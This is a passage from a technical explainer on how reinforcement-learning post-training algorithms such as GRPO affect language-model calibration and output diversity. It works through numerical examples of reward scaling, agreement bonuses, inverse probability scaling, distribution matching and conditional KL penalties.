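Training on a proper score can still make a model overconfident if the training algorithm rescales the score. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether suppressing a certain gene in a biological experiment would strongly affect a pattern of activity in a cell. The model stated a probability, and its reward was the log of the probability it had given to the actual result. The ECE was 0.29 with GRPO, but at most 0.04 with PPO and another standard algorithm.

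The cause is GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group. Suppose that an event happens 70% of the time and that the policy states 0.7 and 0.9 equally often. If the event happens, stating 0.9 earns 0.251 more than stating 0.7. If it doesn't, stating 0.9 earns 1.099 less. On average, 0.9 is worse:

0.7 × 0.251 − 0.3 × 1.099 = −0.154

All the forecasts in a group concern the same result, so GRPO divides by a different number depending on what happened. With two equally common forecasts, the standard deviation is half the gap between their rewards, so every gap becomes 2. Now 0.9 looks better:

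0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8

The division in GRPO eliminates the heavier penalty for being confidently wrong. In a simulation with known probabilities, GRPO pushed every forecast above 0.5 to the maximum and every forecast below 0.5 to the minimum. Removing the division fixed the problem in both experiments without lowering accuracy.

Bereket and Leskovec calculated a similar bias for a Brier reward but did not test it by training a model. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a Brier reward, using a modified GRPO, and achieved good calibration on familiar questions, so the bias does not always prevent good calibration. But a developer who adds a proper scoring rule to the reward should check how the algorithm transforms that reward before the update.

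#### Rewarding agreement between answers

Yu and colleagues try to make a model's answers themselves informative about its confidence. For each question, the model writes eight responses. A correct response gets a bonus proportional to how many of the others agree with it, and an incorrect one gets a bonus proportional to how many disagree. Suppose the correct answer is "Paris", and five responses say "Paris", two say "Lyon" and one says "Nice". Each "Paris" agrees with four of the other seven responses, so it gets a bonus of 0.57. Each "Lyon" gets 0.86, and "Nice" gets 1. Yu and colleagues add this bonus to the ordinary reward for correctness and increase the bonus's weight during training.

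The training discourages agreement on a wrong answer, so a model's answers should end up consistent when they are right and scattered when they are wrong. Yu and colleagues measure confidence as e raised to minus the entropy over the different meanings of those answers, without asking the model how confident it is. They trained three models on HotpotQA and averaged the ECE over that test and three others.

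| Model family | Before training | Correctness only | With the agreement bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.108 |
| Qwen | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.111 |
| Mistral | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.130 |

The bonus lowered accuracy on HotpotQA from 30.8% to 27.0% for Llama and by about one point for the other two models, compared with training on correctness alone. It also gave lower average errors than two methods that train stated confidence, including the one from Damani and colleagues, though one of the two nearly matched it on Mistral, with an error of 0.133. Users have to generate several responses per question and need a way to tell which of them mean the same thing.

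The agreement bonus is not a proper score, so the reward doesn't guarantee calibration. Suppose that, given the model's information, A is right 70% of the time and B 30%, and that the model answers A with probability g. The average bonus is 0.7g + 0.3(1 − g) for A and the same for B. The reward for correctness therefore determines which answer is better, and the best policy always answers A. The results are still encouraging. With more than two possible answers, the bonus discourages the model from settling on one wrong answer, which may explain the improvement.

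The confidence measure also has a small bias. If a model answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and those rates match each answer's chance of being right, 58% of its responses would be right, but its measured confidence would be 0.54.

### Training towards a distribution

Another group of methods trains the model to match a chosen distribution that includes many good texts, rather than to maximise reward alone. If reward were the only objective, the optimal model would produce only the best-scoring text.

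*FlowRL* (2025) aims to match the whole distribution of rewards. This requires learning the normalising constant of its target distribution, which plays the same role as Z in the formula for the RLHF optimum. The paper reports average results on mathematics benchmarks 10.0% above GRPO and 5.1% above PPO, with more varied solutions.

#### Dividing the reward by the probability

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a simpler change, inverse probability scaling, which divides the reward for each outcome by how often the policy currently produces it. If six of eight samples from the toy model are B1 and two are B2, and both answers are correct, each B1 sample gets a reward of 1/0.75 = 1.33 and each B2 sample gets 1/0.25 = 4. Both answers then have a total reward of 8, so sampling an answer more often no longer increases its total reward.

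Training stops changing the probabilities once they are proportional to rewards. B1 and B2 would each have a probability of 0.5, whereas the usual KL penalty would leave B1 nine times as likely. The paper tested this on a grid with several equally good regions, where GRPO and FlowRL both concentrated on one region. In two dimensions, inverse probability scaling reduced the distance to the intended distribution from 0.028 to 0.003, but in four dimensions only from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

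The method could also restore calibration, at least in theory. Suppose again that A is right 70% of the time and B 30%, and a right answer earns 1. The average scaled rewards are 0.7/g and 0.3/(1 − g), which are equal at g = 0.7. The model would then answer A as often as A is right. An ordinary reward can't produce this calibration, but accuracy would fall from 70% to 58% because the model would guess in proportion to the odds instead of always answering A. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would undo the effect, as it did for Bereket and Leskovec's forecasts. The grid test used fixed rewards, so it doesn't show whether the calibration would appear in practice.

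The method has two further problems with long texts. If all eight samples are different essays, each has a frequency of one in eight, so the method increases all the rewards by the same factor and has no effect. To avoid this, someone must first decide which essays count as the same outcome. The target also depends on the reward's zero point, and a reward model trained on human comparisons has no fixed zero.

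#### Matching within a group of samples

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids the normalising constant by comparing only the responses in one group. Its method, distribution-matching policy optimisation (DMPO), gives each response a target share that rises exponentially with its reward. It adds the squared difference between the target shares and the policy's shares to the GRPO loss.

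They tested it on hard optimisation problems, such as finding a short route through many cities, which have a vast number of valid solutions but few good ones. Solutions averaged 43.9% of the best quality, against 40.1% for GRPO, and 43.1% against 38.4% when the problems included images. Performance on mathematics rose by 2.0%. These figures suggest that the model explores better, but they measure the quality of its solutions, which is only indirect evidence of their variety.

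DMPO calculates the policy's shares from the average log probability per token, so it does not make sequence probabilities match the target. Suppose that two correct solutions of 100 tokens have averages of −0.5 and −0.6. Their shares are 0.525 and 0.475, close to the target of one half each. But the sequence probability, which is the product of the token probabilities, is about 22,000 (e^10) times larger for the first solution. The averaging is practical because long responses would otherwise have almost no share. However, it means that the model could match its target closely and still hardly ever write the second solution.

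#### A penalty on correct answers only

An ordinary KL penalty discourages every change from the reference model, including the shift from wrong answers to right ones. Huang and colleagues propose a conditional KL penalty that compares the trained model with the reference model only on how they divide probability among correct answers.

Suppose both B texts are correct and training raises B1 from 0.36 to 0.81 and B2 from 0.04 to 0.09. The ordinary KL divergence from the reference is 0.55, but the conditional divergence is zero because B1 is still nine times as likely as B2. If training instead raises B1 to 0.85 and B2 only to 0.05, the log ratios of new to old probability are 0.86 for B1 and 0.22 for B2, with an average of 0.54. In a group containing one of each, the conditional penalty subtracts 0.32β from B1's reward and adds 0.32β to B2's, without changing the rewards of wrong answers.

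Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems for up to 20 epochs. A conditional penalty with a weight of 1 preserved about as much variety in correct solutions as an ordinary penalty with a weight of 0.3, and gave consistently higher accuracy. Training without a penalty gave the best accuracy on problems like those in the training set, but did badly on much harder ones when the model had many attempts. The conditional penalty generalised better than the ordinary one. Some variety still disappeared, since updates for one response also affect others through the shared weights.

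Of these methods, the conditional penalty keeps the most information from pretraining. Among correct texts, the relative sequence probabilities stay close to the reference model's, so they still partly reflect which solutions people tend to write. The penalty does not calibrate the model's chance of being right, which training can push to 0 or 1. It also needs a checker that can sort responses into right and wrong, so it has no direct equivalent for essays or conversation.

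### Keeping the base model

The simplest option is to let the post-trained model write the answers and use the base model for forecasts. This requires no new training and is the only option here that keeps the original meaning of a sequence probability. The base model is also usually the better forecaster for tasks such as estimating how common a phrase is or how people will act in a long negotiation.

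To estimate confidence in the assistant's answer, a developer could sample short answers from the base model and measure what share agree with it. The developer shouldn't just ask the base model how sure it is, because good calibration of sampled answers evidently doesn't carry over to the confidence a model states. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.53 before any reinforcement learning.

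The base model's forecast is also limited to its own answers. If reinforcement learning has taught the assistant to solve problems that the base model usually fails, the base model's low confidence is weak evidence of whether the assistant is right. The more post-training improves the assistant, the less useful this forecast becomes. Base models are also underconfident when they reason step by step, which is how assistants solve hard problems.

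Training one model to behave in two ways might avoid the need for a second model. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) gives Qwen3-8B numbered roles and rewards each role for good answers that differ from those of the other roles. When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the model named 40 different ones, 122% more than before training. Without a role number, it responds in its standard way. This method recovers variety but not forecasts, because it rewards the roles for differing from each other, not for matching any frequency. A model that switched between answering and forecasting in a similar way would need to be trained with log loss or another proper score in its forecasting mode.

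Developers often release only the final version of a model and not the base model, which is partly why Xiao and colleagues chose to repair finished models. Users of a closed assistant can sample it repeatedly or ask for its confidence, but they need questions with known answers to find out how far to trust either method. The developer could also offer the base model's forecasts as a service without releasing the weights.
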